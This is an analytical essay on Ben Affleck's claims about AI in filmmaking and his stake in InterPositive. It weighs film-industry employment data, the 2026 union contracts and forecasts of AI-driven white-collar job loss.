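Celebitchy's *Ben Affleck used AI ‘for lots of things’ in ‘Animals’* (2026) objected more to the secrecy. Its writer recalled that less than two years earlier people had argued over whether the use of AI in *The Brutalist* should hurt the film's Oscar chances, and said Affleck was now "playing fast and loose" with where he had used it in *Animals*. The comparison is a good one, but it also suggests a reason for his caution. The row over *The Brutalist* began after its editor explained in an interview how the production had used AI to improve the actors' Hungarian. A director who remembered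 that might well keep quiet a few days before a premiere.

Affleck was also slightly more forthcoming than most of the coverage suggests. Celebitchy quotes a longer version of his answer, from Deadline, in which he says the film "doesn't have visual effects" and that AI let the production "move in some cases more quickly", mostly in post-production, and do things it otherwise couldn't have done. By "visual effects" he presumably meant spaceships and the like, since replacing a background is a visual effect too. The rest of the answer bears on his claim about jobs, because doing new things can create work, but doing the old things faster usually means someone spends fewer days on them, unless the director fills the time with something else.

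Fox News gave the friendliest account, but neither it nor the A.V. Club showed whether films that use AI employ fewer people. Of these accounts, only Fore's included employment figures.

Many people in Hollywood had reasons to be suspicious before Affleck spoke. AI was one of the main issues in the 2023 strikes, and the week Bloomberg reported InterPositive's price, the Writers Guild of America published contract demands that included stronger protection against AI. Netflix's own directors disagree about the technology. Guillermo del Toro, who made *Frankenstein* for the company, said in October 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI. This helps explain why a Netflix adviser's reassurance about jobs was unlikely to convince everyone, though none of it was a reply to the "propaganda" remark.

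### Does his stake discredit him?

Jones's sarcasm rests on a reasonable argument. Affleck has made money from AI and may make more, so he would probably praise it whether or not it deserved the praise, and his praise is therefore weak evidence. As with the roofer, though, a motive for making a claim is a reason to look for other evidence, not proof that the claim is false. Affleck can hardly object to that scrutiny, because he told Rogan to be suspicious of AI companies that talk up the technology to justify their valuations.

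Affleck's stake matters most for his claims about film jobs, where he has the most to gain. InterPositive's tools are useful to Netflix only if directors, crews and unions will work with them, and people accept a tool more readily if they believe they won't lose their jobs to it. Affleck also runs a production company, which would benefit from cheaper post-production. He has much less to gain from persuading anyone that banks and law firms will keep their staff.

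Affleck may even benefit if people believe the warnings of extinction. People who take the danger seriously mostly want limits on the largest and most capable models. Such limits would hardly affect a company that trains small models on a film's own footage, and they might slow down its competitors, the makers of text-to-video models. He does have a fairly weak motive to calm fears of AI in general, since frightened viewers might avoid *Animals*. But he has no special knowledge of extinction risk, so his word on it would not be strong evidence even if he hadn't sold the company.

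His defenders can point out that he held much the same views before Netflix paid him. In November 2024, sixteen months before the sale, and again in January 2026, he called AI a tool and doubted that it would replace filmmakers. These statements rule out the charge that Netflix's money changed his mind, but they don't show that he was disinterested, because he already had his stake in InterPositive on both occasions. No Film School noted that his arguments about AI had gone viral shortly before the company became publicly known.

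Affleck's silence about his financial stake is a better ground for criticism than the stake itself. Listeners can allow for a speaker's interest only if they know about it, and Rogan's listeners did not. Affleck may have had ordinary business reasons for secrecy, as many founders do, but he could have mentioned that he had money in the field without giving details. The sale was public by the time of Screentime, so this criticism applies much less to what he said there.

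Some of what he said in January also suited the company. He told Rogan that AI's progress was levelling off and that it would remain a tool. InterPositive was worth the most if that forecast was right, although a founder trying to sell an AI company might have been expected to say the opposite. If a model could turn a script into a convincing film in three years, there would be no dailies, and nobody would need software to repair them. InterPositive was worth $587 million only if people would go on shooting films with cameras for a good while. Netflix announced the purchase seven weeks after the podcast, though Affleck may not have been thinking about the price when he made the forecast.

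Affleck's views may match his investments because the views came first. He says he started InterPositive because he thought existing models were bad at filmmaking and a tool made for filmmakers would be better. If so, his willingness to put years of work into the company is some evidence that he was sincere. But his account comes from a statement written for Netflix's announcement, so it deserves some caution. He could also be sincere and still be wrong, particularly after four years of hoping to be right.

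His present incentives are probably smaller than the headlines imply. He and the other owners have their cash, and nothing in the public terms suggests that they would have to return it if the tools disappointed. If the outstanding payments come to $13 million or less, they are small compared with what the owners have already received. He still has a stake in his position at Netflix, his films there and his reputation, which he has now tied to the idea that AI can be good for filmmakers. His reputation may matter most to him, since he is already rich.

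People usually give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. Affleck's 2024 warning that visual effects workers were "in trouble" looks like one, or is at least an awkward thing for the founder of a post-production company to say about the people whose work his software would do. His October 2026 statement that his tools were not about "replacing anybody, ever" deserves less weight because a seller would be expected to say it. But each remark also suited its audience. He gave the warning at an investor conference, where lower labour costs are good news, and the later assurance when he needed the goodwill of crews.

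Affleck's experience is still relevant because he has watched the software being used on real productions, which few of his critics have done, and he could be right about what happened on *Animals*. To let others check, he and Netflix would need to publish how many people worked on the film's post-production and for how many weeks, including people at outside companies, along with the same figures for a similar film made without the tools. The credits alone wouldn't be enough because they don't list hours.

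## Do films that use AI employ as many people?

Affleck's remark that "more people technically are being employed" was about the number of people who work on a film. That number can stay the same while the crew's paid hours fall. Even if neither changes, the industry can lose jobs if studios make fewer films.

Suppose a film's effects take 100 artists 20 weeks each, or 2,000 weeks of paid work. For the next film, the studio adds two AI specialists, and all 102 people finish the same amount of work in 12 weeks. The second film employs more people but provides only 1,224 weeks of paid work, a 39% drop that will matter more to the artists than the higher headcount.

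At Screentime, Affleck gave no figures for people, hours or jobs, so the evidence has to come from other filmmakers' reports, his own company's statements to the patent office, and government statistics.

### Films that AI made affordable

His remark is most plausible when AI lets a film include something it couldn't otherwise have afforded. *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a December 2024 article in The Hollywood Reporter, describes the making of *Here*, in which Tom Hanks plays one man from high school to old age. A generative AI tool made him look younger, and the film cost $45 million. Its virtual production supervisor, Jim Geduldick, said that doing so many effects in the older way would have cost too much and the film "wouldn't have been able to get done". If he is right, AI helped create every job on the crew. But the director could have cast younger actors in the early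 scenes, as directors usually have, and the film would then have employed a few more people.

Netflix says AI has helped its productions in a similar way. Gerut (2026) reported in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that the company's creative partners had used generative AI on 300 titles by mid-July, mostly in post-production. Ted Sarandos said that some productions would otherwise have scaled back important shots for lack of money or time. When a director uses AI for a battle scene she would otherwise have cut, the scene gives a few people work without taking it from anyone.

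Sarandos's most detailed example is less reassuring. *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary series, includes 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, which he said took half the time and half the money. Wages make up much of the cost of effects, so the footage probably took far fewer paid hours than without AI. But Sarandos didn't say how many people made it or what he was comparing it with. If the alternative was a narrator talking over old paintings, the AI footage may have created work.

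Extras present the same difficulty. In February 2022, the makers of *Creed III* asked hundreds of background actors at a boxing-match scene to go into a tent, one at a time, and cheer in front of a ring of small cameras. According to Bloomberg (2023), the production told them it would use the scans to make 200 people look like thousands. It would probably never have hired thousands, since filmmakers had been multiplying crowds by computer for years, but it might have hired 400. Someone counting extras on the set would have seen the 200 who were hired but not the others who might have been. So Affleck could describe the sets he has seen accurately and still miss jobs that AI removed.

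### The savings InterPositive projected

In November 2024, the month he told investors that effects workers were in trouble, Affleck filed a patent application that included estimates of how much money the technology of InterPositive, the company he later sold, would save. Dade Hayes of the trade outlet Deadline obtained the application, and Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix* summarises what he found. One estimate, described as conservative, put the possible savings at 10% to 20% or more of a production's below-the-line costs, which cover crew, extras, sets, equipment and effects but not writers, the director, producers or lead actors.

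The table gives the projections for each category. The last column, calculated from them, shows how many more films studios would have to make to spend as much on that category as before.

| Category | Projected saving per film | Extra films needed to keep spending level |
|---|---|---|
| Extras and stand-ins | 70% | 233% |
| Visual effects | 50% | 100% |
| Set dressing | 40% | 67% |
| Additional units away from the main location | 40% | 67% |
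| Art department | 30% | 43% |
| Whole below-the-line budget, in InterPositive's example | 22% | 28% |

These are sales projections, not results. InterPositive had a reason to make them large, because the application describes AI companies "charging a fraction of the cost savings as their fee". Patent examiners check whether an invention is new and non-obvious but don't audit its business forecasts.

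The projections are also about spending, which can fall without reducing work. A production could save on set dressing by renting fewer sofas, for example. But most spending on extras is their pay, so a production could hardly cut it by 70% without hiring far fewer extras or hiring them for far fewer days.

Beverly Boy's *10 Things to Know About Ben Affleck's AI Patent Filings* lists another target, a physical production schedule 20% shorter from "day one". This is a weaker source, a blog post from a video production company, but if the post is accurate, the target bears directly on what Affleck said at Screentime. If a crew of 150 shoots for 40 days instead of 50, the film employs the same number of people, but those paid by the day earn a fifth less. The post also mentions less need for second units, aerial photography and reshoots, which often employ separate crews.

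The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks* objects that the "costs" in the application are mostly people. It notes that Affleck has since switched from talking about costs to talking about "creators", a word that seems to cover only the jobs he has done himself. The application includes a promise not to supplant "the creative vision and direction of human filmmakers", but a set dresser could lose her job without that promise being broken. The application also discusses recruiting "ambassadors" to make directors more comfortable with AI.

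By March 2026, Affleck was presenting the technology as a source of jobs. In the video Netflix released with the sale, he told viewers they would get more episodes of their favourite shows and "more human work". He could be right about more work even if every projection in the application comes true, as long as studios make enough extra films.

### How many extra films would be enough?

InterPositive illustrated its projections with a film whose below-the-line budget is $32.1 million. It estimated that its tools could save $7 million of that, or about 22%, leaving $25.1 million. If the labour on each film fell by the same 22%, studios would have to make about 28% more films to keep total employment level (32.1 ÷ 25.1 = 1.28).

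This calculation assumes that spending on wages falls by the same proportion as other costs, pay rates stay the same, and the extra films resemble the old ones and use the same tools. Studios would need to make fewer extra films if the savings came mainly from flights and materials, and more if they came mainly from wages.

The required increase in output also grows faster than the labour saving. If each film needs a fraction *s* less labour, output has to rise by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), which is 11% for a saving of 10% but 100% for a saving of 50%. For Affleck's theory to hold for effects artists, the number of films therefore has to double, while for the industry as a whole it has to rise by only about a quarter.

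Sarandos said in July that Netflix's savings "will likely be reinvested into more content", as Affleck's theory predicts. But even a studio that reinvests every dollar it saves might not make 28% more films. Suppose the film in InterPositive's example costs $50 million in total, including $17.9 million for its writers, director, producers and stars. AI brings the total down to $43 million. On the same budget, the studio can make only 16% more films, because each extra film needs a script and stars too. Its spending on writers, directors, producers and stars, the jobs Affleck does, rises by 16%, while its below-the-line spending falls by 9%.

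A growing budget could make up the difference. Gerut reported that Netflix spent $16.2 billion on content in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2025, and expected a rise of about 10% in 2026. A studio that reinvested all its savings and also raised its budget by 10% would make about 28% more films, just enough to keep the amount of below-the-line work the same. Without AI, the same budget increase would have raised that work by 10%. Employment can therefore hold steady even while AI is eliminating jobs, and the loss wouldn't show up in the total.

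Netflix is also a favourable case, because its spending was already growing. But some of that growth is going to live programming, which needs little set dressing. Netflix also spent $4.7 billion buying back shares in the second quarter of 2026, partly with the fee it received when the Warner Bros. deal collapsed. It could spend its AI savings on buybacks too.

Other sellers project savings in the same range. The head of Promise, an AI studio in Culver City, estimates that films combining human actors with AI could cost 20% to 50% less than conventional ones, according to eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood's Traditional Production Model*. For the horror film *Touch Grass*, Promise used an AI model to generate a meadow around an actor in real time, so the crew could change locations without building sets or traveling.

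### Film employment since 2016

Fore set Affleck's remark against Labor Department figures, which show that American film and video production lost 49,000 jobs between 2016 and 2026, a fall of 21%. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), which gives 234,000 jobs in February 2016 and 185,200 in February 2026. Comparing two months ten years apart hides most of what happened between them. These are yearly averages, calculated from the Bureau's monthly figures:

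| Year | Average jobs in film and video production |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 240,000 |
| 2018 | 245,000 |
| 2019 | 244,000 |
| 2020 | 192,000 |
| 2021 | 258,000 |
| 2022 | 280,000 |
| 2023 | 228,000 |
| 2024 | 217,000 |
| 2025 | 193,000 |

Employment hardly changed until the pandemic, when the industry lost 109,000 jobs in three months. Employment then grew well past its old level and reached 289,000 in October 2022. The industry has since lost about 104,000 jobs, or 36%, so the recent decline is much steeper than the ten-year figure suggests.

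Most of the job losses happened too early for AI to have caused them. By April 2023, the last month before the writers' strike, production had already lost 37,000 jobs from its peak. ChatGPT was five months old, and no studio had a tool that could relight a scene or generate a usable shot from a description. The end of the streaming boom is a more likely cause. According to The Hollywood Reporter's article, studios had been "viciously competing" for subscribers with new shows, and then began to care more about profit.

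Employment then fell during the 2023 strikes, from 252,000 in April to 204,000 in October. It recovered to 233,000 by February 2024, then fell again to 197,000 by November. AI tools were improving quickly in those months, but studios were also commissioning less. Affleck told Rogan that buyers had cut their spending by 20–25% since the strikes, a cut large enough to explain the second fall without AI.

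The decline has slowed since late 2024. Production averaged about 198,000 jobs from December 2024 to February 2025 and about 191,000 a year later, a 4% drop. These are three-month averages because the monthly figures fluctuate. AI came into much wider use over that year, so the small drop makes a large effect on production jobs by early 2026 unlikely, unless something else was pushing employment up at the same time.

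Some of the lost jobs have moved. The Bureau counts only jobs in the United States, so its figures fall when a production goes to Budapest instead of Los Angeles, even if the crew is just as large. California's losses suggest that location matters. According to FRED's *All Employees*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, the state's film and video industries went from 166,900 jobs in 2022 to 126,400 in 2024, a drop of 24%. FRED's *Employment for Information* shows a national drop of 15% over the same two years. The comparison is rough because only the national series includes the self-employed. California's larger drop could mean that work left for other states and countries, or that a slump hit hardest where the industry is most concentrated. The state's production jobs have since steadied, with 89,800 in November 2025 and 93,100 in March 2026.

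Many film workers are freelancers, whom a count of employees can miss. The national series includes the self-employed, along with cinema staff. It shows that the industry had 413,900 jobs in 2025, 13% fewer than in 2016 and the same number as in 2003.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* contains the figures that look most like automation. The two industries together used 14.8% less labour in 2023 and a further 6.5% less in 2024, while their output rose by 3.7% and then fell by 1.4%. Over the two years, they produced slightly more with about a fifth less labour, which is roughly what InterPositive promised its customers.

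A more ordinary explanation is that studios can keep selling finished films while their crews are on strike, and those sales count as output. The reverse seems to have happened in 2021, when labour rose by 33.7% and output by only 14% as crews went back to work on films that would earn money later. Figures for 2025 and 2026 will be a better test because strikes and the pandemic will distort them less.

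The newest monthly figures are inconclusive. Film and sound recording together had 328,400 jobs in October 2026, slightly more than the 324,600 in August. But the unemployment rate among people who had last worked in these industries rose from 10.7% in September to 19.3% in October. That rate comes from a household survey that probably includes few film workers, so it can swing widely by chance. If it stays near 19% for several months, that will be much stronger evidence of a real rise in unemployment.

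Fore called the 49,000 lost jobs a "backdrop" to Affleck's experience, which is fair. The figure doesn't disprove Affleck's remark, because the Bureau doesn't separate films made with AI from the rest. But it also gives no sign that AI has brought the extra production he has been predicting since 2024.

### Visual effects artists

The statistics are least helpful for effects workers, who Affleck once said were in trouble. The official industry classification separates companies that specialise in effects and other post-production from production companies, so the 49,000 excludes their staff. Much of the work is also done abroad, where layoffs wouldn't change American jobs figures. According to The Hollywood Reporter's article, studios send most effects work to outside companies such as Weta FX, DNEG and MPC, partly to collect overseas tax credits.

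Effects work is an obvious candidate for automation because it is slow, expensive and repetitive. A two-hour film has 172,800 frames, at 24 a second, and artists often have to adjust the movement, light and colour in every frame of a shot so that the added parts match the rest. Geduldick, who credited AI with getting *Here* made, said "You won't need a 300 person VFX team; that may be true", but he expected that a production would still need "a dedicated set of artists to wield the AI".

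He didn't say how large that set would be. If it were 100 people, studios would need to make three times as many films like *Here* to employ the same number of artists. His two statements are compatible, since a tool can make a film possible and also reduce the number of people needed to make it. But they mean that we can learn little about effects artists in general from one successful production.

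The best precedent for optimism is the arrival of computer-generated effects in the 1990s. Computers made many shots cheaper or possible for the first time, and after *Jurassic Park* directors wanted so many of them that effects became a much larger business. Directors may well respond to AI the same way. But each new shot in the 1990s needed people at computers to make it, and AI tools are meant to do much of that work, so demand would have to grow faster this time to employ the same number of artists.

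Jason Fisher, a former head of production at Disney+ who now runs a consultancy, thinks the change will also reach the set. He calls the emerging method a "gray stage", according to Moneywise. Actors perform in a bare studio, and AI adds the background, extras and lighting afterwards. This would be a much bigger change than repairing a few shots, and would take work from carpenters, electricians and location crews.

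The only direct evidence on jobs is the 2024 survey of entertainment leaders, most of whom reported that jobs had been cut or merged. The survey is two years old and counted companies rather than jobs. It is still evidence that AI has replaced some workers, and Affleck has offered no count of his own.

### What the 2026 union contracts protect

Affleck told Rogan that the guilds would manage the change. Two of them have since signed new four-year contracts, which protect writers and performers much better than the people who build sets, light scenes and do post-production work.

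Writers approved their 2026 agreement in April with 90% in favour, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). It keeps the AI protections they won in 2023. It also requires companies to notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and lets the union ask for talks about payment. In its summary of the terms, the union attributes the shortage of writing jobs to "industry contraction" and doesn't mention AI as a cause. It had just bargained over AI and had good reason to blame it if it could, so this is fairly good evidence that the slump has other causes.

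The contract that actors approved in June restricts "synthetic performers", characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, a producer who wants to use one must show that it would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The contract doesn't define that phrase. If the two sides can't agree, the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the wages a human would have earned.

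The damages matter because synthetic performers are attractive mainly for being cheap. The investor Kevin O'Leary argued in October 2025 that AI extras could save productions millions of dollars. Duke University reports that the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, wanted penalties that would wipe out savings from synthetic actors. He partly succeeded, since an arbitrator may award such a sum but doesn't have to.

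Digital replicas of real actors are easier to use. Producers need an "articulable business reason" to scan someone and can't use a replica to replace a performer during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The first condition may not prevent much scanning, because any producer can cite saving money as a business reason. The second protects the union's power to strike, which may matter more to its members in the long run.

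Everyset reports that the 2026 contract raised the cap on the number of extras who work on union terms from 25 to 26 for television, kept it at 85 for films, and clarified that it also applies to some large streaming films. In a crowd of 200, like the one in *Creed III*, 115 people would fall outside the cap. The cap also doesn't require producers to hire a crowd at all, so it gives limited protection against a tool that is said to cut spending on extras by 70%.

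InterPositive's tools have little to do with the uses of AI that the unions have fought hardest. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in March that the unions had concentrated on synthetic actors and AI writing, and that InterPositive's software involves neither. It speeds up relighting, compositing (combining several images into one shot) and continuity work. Large numbers of effects artists are employed to do this work, and most effects companies have no union.

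A contract can directly protect the number of people on a production by setting a minimum. Writers have one, and their new contract requires more streaming shows to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, who runs the series. Animators wanted minimums too. In 2024, their union reached a tentative deal that let studios require the use of AI with advance notice. The director Mike Rianda, who was on the union's negotiating committee, urged members to reject it, writing, "We didn't get staffing minimums to protect crew sizes from AI job losses."

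## Are forecasts of mass white-collar job loss propaganda?

Most American office workers have no union to bargain over staffing, so a contract like the writers' won't protect them if AI becomes able to do their work. The forecast Affleck dismissed was about these workers. He could be wrong that it is propaganda but right that it won't come true, or vice versa.

### A figure from May 2025

The best-known source of the figure is Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported on 28 May that he thought AI could wipe out half of them and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Counting from the interview, that is between May 2026 and May 2030. Axios said "could" and gave no probability.

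Amodei's second number implies much larger job losses than his first, though people usually quote the first. By one recent count, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If a fifth of them are entry-level, losing half of those would eliminate about 3.2 million jobs. But raising unemployment from its present 4% to 10%, in a workforce of roughly 170 million, would put about 10 million more people out of work. So Amodei either was using a broader definition of white-collar work or expected the losses to spread well beyond junior staff.

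Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, also left out "entry-level" when he said in mid-2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the country. By the same count, that is about 16 million people. Affleck may have been thinking of Farley's prediction or misremembering Amodei's. Amodei's is easier to test because it has a deadline.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass. In May he was more hopeful, suggesting that people whose jobs were 90% automated would do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. In June he said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Lichtenberg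 mentions no new figure or deadline to replace those of 2025.

### How the losses would happen

Axios described the expected sequence, in which AI companies improve their models until the models match people at more and more office tasks. Employers then notice the savings "almost overnight". They stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the staff they still have. If this is right, the first sign would be a shortage of job openings, with few layoffs.

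Past machines also replaced workers, and most of those workers or their children found other work. Forecasters like Amodei have a serious reason to think AI could be different. A loom only weaves, so a displaced weaver could move to work that no machine did. If AI can learn the new work about as quickly as people can, moving to it won't help displaced workers for long.

Amodei's hopeful remark in May depends on demand, as do Affleck's hopes for cheaper films. If AI does 90% of a job, customers must want ten times as much output for everyone to stay employed. They might want ten times as much software, but probably not ten times as many tax returns. Lichtenberg adds that markets need time to adjust, and Amodei himself says AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

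The rapid rise in AI agents' scores on real freelance projects is good evidence for the first step in the sequence. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports a broader test, in which people with experience in the relevant job rated AI's answers to thousands of realistic text-based tasks. It also estimates that progress is fast. The paper is less alarming about the later steps, because the effect on jobs depends on how widely employers adopt AI. It concludes that governments still have time to prepare.

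### Why many economists expect less

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Anthropic's Claude to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few such tasks.

McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". Every job in the Labor Department's database includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, so someone still has to direct it and catch its mistakes. But people can lose their jobs even if their occupation survives. If AI does 60% of the work in a ten-person office, the employer may keep only four people.

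The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters, AI company employees and the general public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the abstract, the median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but expected only a small fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. An ageing population would cause a fall of about that size anyway.

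Economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, according to the figures Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, they expected 6% unemployment in 2030, far below Amodei's 10–20%. But they also expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6% to 59%, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The share of adults with a job would therefore drop from about 60% to about 55.5%. If everyone who left the labor force had kept looking for work, unemployment would be around 11%.

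Ageing would account for some of that drop. Even so, the economists' forecast for AI advancing that fast isn't far from the bottom of Amodei's range. They disagree with him mainly about how likely such fast progress is, and they gave their forecasts before most of this year's progress.

Joseph Briggs, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, is between the two. In October 2026 he estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers if it eventually raises productivity by 15% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Slower hiring would reduce employment by a further 3%. In August 2025 he had put displacement at 6% to 7%.

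In June, Briggs had said that 9% meant about 15 million people over a decade. That is 1.5 million a year, roughly the number American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Most people who lose a job find another, so losing 15 million jobs over ten years needn't produce mass unemployment, though losing them over two years might.

### Layoffs and missing jobs

American unemployment fell slightly to 4.0% in November 2026. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because 178,000 people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

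The unemployment rate could therefore be missing some job losses, but not many. If those million people had stayed in the workforce and none had found work, unemployment would be about 4.6%.

Goldman Sachs also counts layoffs, but only those that a company announced and attributed to AI. Its total between May 2023 and October 2026 was 208,000, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This count leaves out vacancies that managers chose not to fill.

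The total probably also includes layoffs that AI didn't cause. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather blame AI than admit the mistake, a practice known as "AI washing". According to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026), many economists regard such explanations as a smokescreen. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced layoffs, has said that the money for those jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is doing the work.

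In May 2026, Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 job cuts that employers blamed on AI, the most in any month and about 40% of all the cuts it recorded that month. In October it recorded 1,265. AI didn't become less capable over the summer, so the monthly count probably depends heavily on a few big announcements and on which explanation employers favor at the time.

Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Subtracting the 208,000 announced layoffs from that figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because one is an estimate of growth above a trend and the other is a count of announcements. The construction jobs also end when the data centre opens, and few laid-off marketers become electricians. Goldman's model gives a better estimate of the losses in the industries AI affects, a net drag of about 11,000 jobs a month as of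 June. That is about twice the monthly average of announced layoffs, which would make sense if many of the losses come from posts that employers never fill.

The largest figure, 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Their report, which Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise in *1m+ missing jobs*, projects the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward to the present. On that trend, the US would now have 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has 31.9 million. The researchers say employers never hired people for the missing jobs.

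The 1.5 million figure is an estimate that assumes growth would have continued at its old pace, not a count of jobs lost. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 jobs, or about 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The end of the boom could explain why white-collar employment returned to its earlier trend, but it less obviously explains a fall well below that trend.

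Differences between industries make AI a more plausible cause. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes Goldman as saying in August that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, Goldman had written in a memo that they were spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

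### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present the most detailed evidence on junior staff. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American companies, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compared employment by age.

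They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Even in the most exposed group of occupations, employment grew by about 4% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 6% overall. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. By June 2026, their employment had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

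Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and it didn't appear where people mainly use AI to help them work. A general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. Without adjustments, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates in general, or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own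 effect. The sample also includes only companies that existed throughout the period, so it omits graduates who joined newer ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, offer a rival explanation. Using monthly unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. The rise followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and once they accounted for that, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. In more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that 2021 graduates were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates.

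This is strong evidence that something other than AI started the trouble, but it is weaker evidence about the past year. The unemployment records end in October 2025, and the LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024. New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so the unemployment records miss many of the people most at risk. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and on its own that adjustment barely changed their result. The gap they measured grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

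Both groups may be right about the period they cover best. Higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom could have started the slump, and AI could then have prolonged it for young workers. Nobody has yet separated the two effects convincingly.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) classifies graduates by what they studied instead of by the job they got, so it still counts a computer science graduate who ends up working in a coffee shop, whom figures for programmers would miss. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment among the graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some of them, particularly in computer science, face a job market as tough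 as in a major recession. But many exposed subjects lead to jobs in technology, which also suffered from higher interest rates, so this method doesn't isolate the effect of AI either.

Other researchers see less cause for concern. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI doesn't appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates. It notes that in 2017 young graduates were more likely than they are today to be in jobs that don't require a degree. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found slower wage growth in exposed occupations but no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment but not in base pay.

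Older workers aren't necessarily safe. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that among workers who lose their jobs, those aged 35 and over suffer most. Employers have been slow to hire young people, but so far few older workers have had to look for a new job because of AI.

The forecast itself might also be reducing hiring. NPower (2026), a job-training charity, held four discussions with employers in November 2025 and found that they weren't yet replacing junior staff with AI but were "hedging" because they didn't know which jobs it would change. If that is common, young people can lose openings before AI does the work. However, Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but didn't change their hiring plans.

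### How much a calm labour market proves

Low unemployment in 2026 can't disprove a forecast that has until 2030 to come true, but it should make people slightly less confident in it. Suppose someone gave Amodei's forecast a 25% chance and thought that, if it came true, it was equally likely to do so at any point between May 2026 and May 2030. By the end of November 2026, an eighth of that period had passed without mass unemployment, so their estimate should fall to about 23%.

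It should fall further if she expected clear warning signs by now. In 2025, Axios reported a common view that AI would hit jobs "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year". Nothing sudden happened in 2026. The gap in young people's hiring does resemble the gradual part, so it matters a lot whether AI caused it.

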